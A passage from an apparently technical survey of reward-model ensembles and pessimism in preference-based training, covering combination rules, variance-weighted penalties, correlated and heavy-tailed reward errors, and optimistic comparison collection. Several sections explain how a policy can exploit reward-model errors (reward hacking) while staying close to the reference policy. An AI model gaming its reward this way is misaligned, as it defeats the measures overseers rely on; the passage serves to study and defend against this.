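| Mean | 0.04 | 1.50 | 2.48 | 2.15 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.24 | 1.59 | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| Median | 0.15 | 1.45 | 2.43 | 2.15 |

The combination rule mattered much less than the size of the reward models or the strength of the penalty. With small models and a weak penalty, subtracting the standard deviation raised the score by 0.2, but doubling $\lambda$ raised it by 1.29 to 1.46, depending on the rule. With large models, the same subtraction slightly lowered the score.

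Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that their scores for a single response varied widely. Their method weights each response's term in the Kullback-Leibler penalty by the variance of that response's score, so the policy stays closer to the reference policy where the reward models disagree. In a simulated choice among three actions, a policy that ignored the variances did worse than random choice in 39% of cases, compared with 0.15% for one that used them.

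The theorem assumes that errors are independent between responses, normally distributed and zero on average. The stated solution, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/(\beta\sigma^2)}$, also has a mistake, because adding a constant to every reward would change the policy but does not affect the original problem. The correct solution subtracts a constant from $\hat r$ before dividing by the variance, with the constant chosen so that the probabilities sum to one.

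The experiments trained 80 ordinary and 80 variance-aware policies for each combination of language model and reward model. The rewards of the variance-aware policies consistently varied less. One design used the ten reward models, with a separate model as the true reward. In the others, a language model gave a range of scores for each response, the training reward was a random point in that range, and the midpoint of the range counted as the true reward. Errors in these tests average to zero by construction, so the tests can't show whether the method protects against a bias that every score shares.

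### Which tabular guarantees carry over

A confidence set protects the agent only if it contains the true reward, and it may not if the assumptions behind it are wrong. The true reward may not be linear in the chosen features, or annotators may share a bias, for instance towards long or confident answers. With such a bias, more comparisons shrink the set around a function that rewards length or confidence, just as more trials in an inaccurate simulator give a more precise estimate of the wrong model. Preferences also need not come from a reward function, since a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that, for general preferences, data covering a single good policy are no longer enough for a guarantee.

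**Shared errors.** If ten reward models had independent errors, each as likely to be positive as negative, all ten would overrate a given response with probability 1/1,024. If the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the probability is 1/11. Training makes this worse by searching over many responses. At that correlation, every model would overrate about nine of 100 candidates, and no combination rule could detect this from the scores alone. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier experiments that different random seeds or models do not guarantee different errors on the responses that optimization finds. Eisenstein and colleagues obtained a slightly higher score (2.65 versus 2.56 at $\lambda = 0.01$) when the large models also differed in their pretraining.

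**Heavy-tailed errors.** Suppose that, on the reference policy's responses, the reward model's error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, regardless of the response's true quality. Errors above 10,000 then have probability $10^{-12}$ and average 15,000. A policy that raises the total probability of these responses to 1%, without changing their relative frequencies, raises the learned reward by about 150. Its true reward hardly changes, and its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference policy is only 0.22. More generally, giving errors above $t$ a total probability of $1/\sqrt t$ raises the learned reward by at least about $\sqrt t$, while the divergence approaches zero as $t$ grows. A Kullback-Leibler penalty therefore cannot prevent a policy from exploiting these errors, whatever its coefficient.

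The chi-squared divergence of the same 1% policy is about 100 million, so a chi-squared penalty rules it out. This works only if the errors have finite variance, because otherwise $\varepsilon$ in the bound is infinite. Limiting the reward model's output to a fixed range ensures this, although $\varepsilon$ may still be large.

The distribution of possible rewards for a single response can also have a heavy tail. If the lower tail is heavy, the robust formula can give minus infinity. Hahami and colleagues suggest using CVaR instead, which is finite whenever the mean is.

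A reward model with low average error can still lead to large losses. In the example with a worthless response, the model's root-mean-square error is only 0.1, but the policy trained with the weaker Kullback-Leibler penalty loses 3.4 on average. Pessimism reduces such losses but cannot eliminate them. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, for any selection method and any coverage coefficient $C$ from 16 up to the largest possible, the method loses at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ for some true reward and some reward model with error $\varepsilon$. The chi-squared bound of $2\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ is therefore within a factor of eight of the best possible. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 100$, the two bounds are 0.25 and 2. A good response that the reference policy almost never produces has a very large $C$, so the upper bound is too loose to ensure that a method finds it.

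### Optimism when collecting comparisons

In the example with three responses, a pessimistic policy answers with B, but another comparison between A and B would add almost no useful information. C might be much better, and 100 more comparisons between A and C would reduce the standard error from 1.15 to about 0.2. An agent can be optimistic when choosing what to compare and pessimistic when choosing what to deploy, because a bad response does little harm when an annotator reads it, whereas a deployed system may give it to many users.

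Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the two responses whose feature difference has the largest uncertainty under $\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}$. This explores every direction equally, so it also compares responses that are almost certainly bad. An optimistic rule uses an upper confidence bound to concentrate on responses that might be good. Huang, Zhan and colleagues find that pessimism and optimism need different conditions in DPO. The pessimistic version, whose imitation term pulls the policy towards the data, has a guarantee that requires a convex set of policies, which language models do not form. Reversing the term's sign gives an optimistic version whose guarantee does not require convexity, provided new comparisons can be collected during training.

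Exploration, like pessimism, needs uncertainty estimates that track real errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. Barla and colleagues leave open whether an optimistic version of their ensemble would improve on existing exploration methods.

No published experiment appears to have tested a Hurwicz mixture over reward models, with weight $\alpha$ on the lowest score and $1-\alpha$ on the highest. Hahami and colleagues derive a pessimistic and an optimistic score but do not mix them. If the possible rewards were normally distributed, mixing these two scores would give

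$$\mu + (1-2\alpha)\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

which for $\alpha$ above 1/2 is the familiar variance penalty with a smaller coefficient. Existing tests of that penalty therefore already provide some evidence about such mixtures.

A mixture of the lowest and highest scores behaves differently when the scores are skewed. The response that two of ten models flag would score $4-5\alpha$, which is higher than the undisputed response's score of 2 if $\alpha$ is below 0.4. But it would get the same score if eight of the ten models flagged it, so the rule ignores how many models object, which a designer would probably want to take into account.
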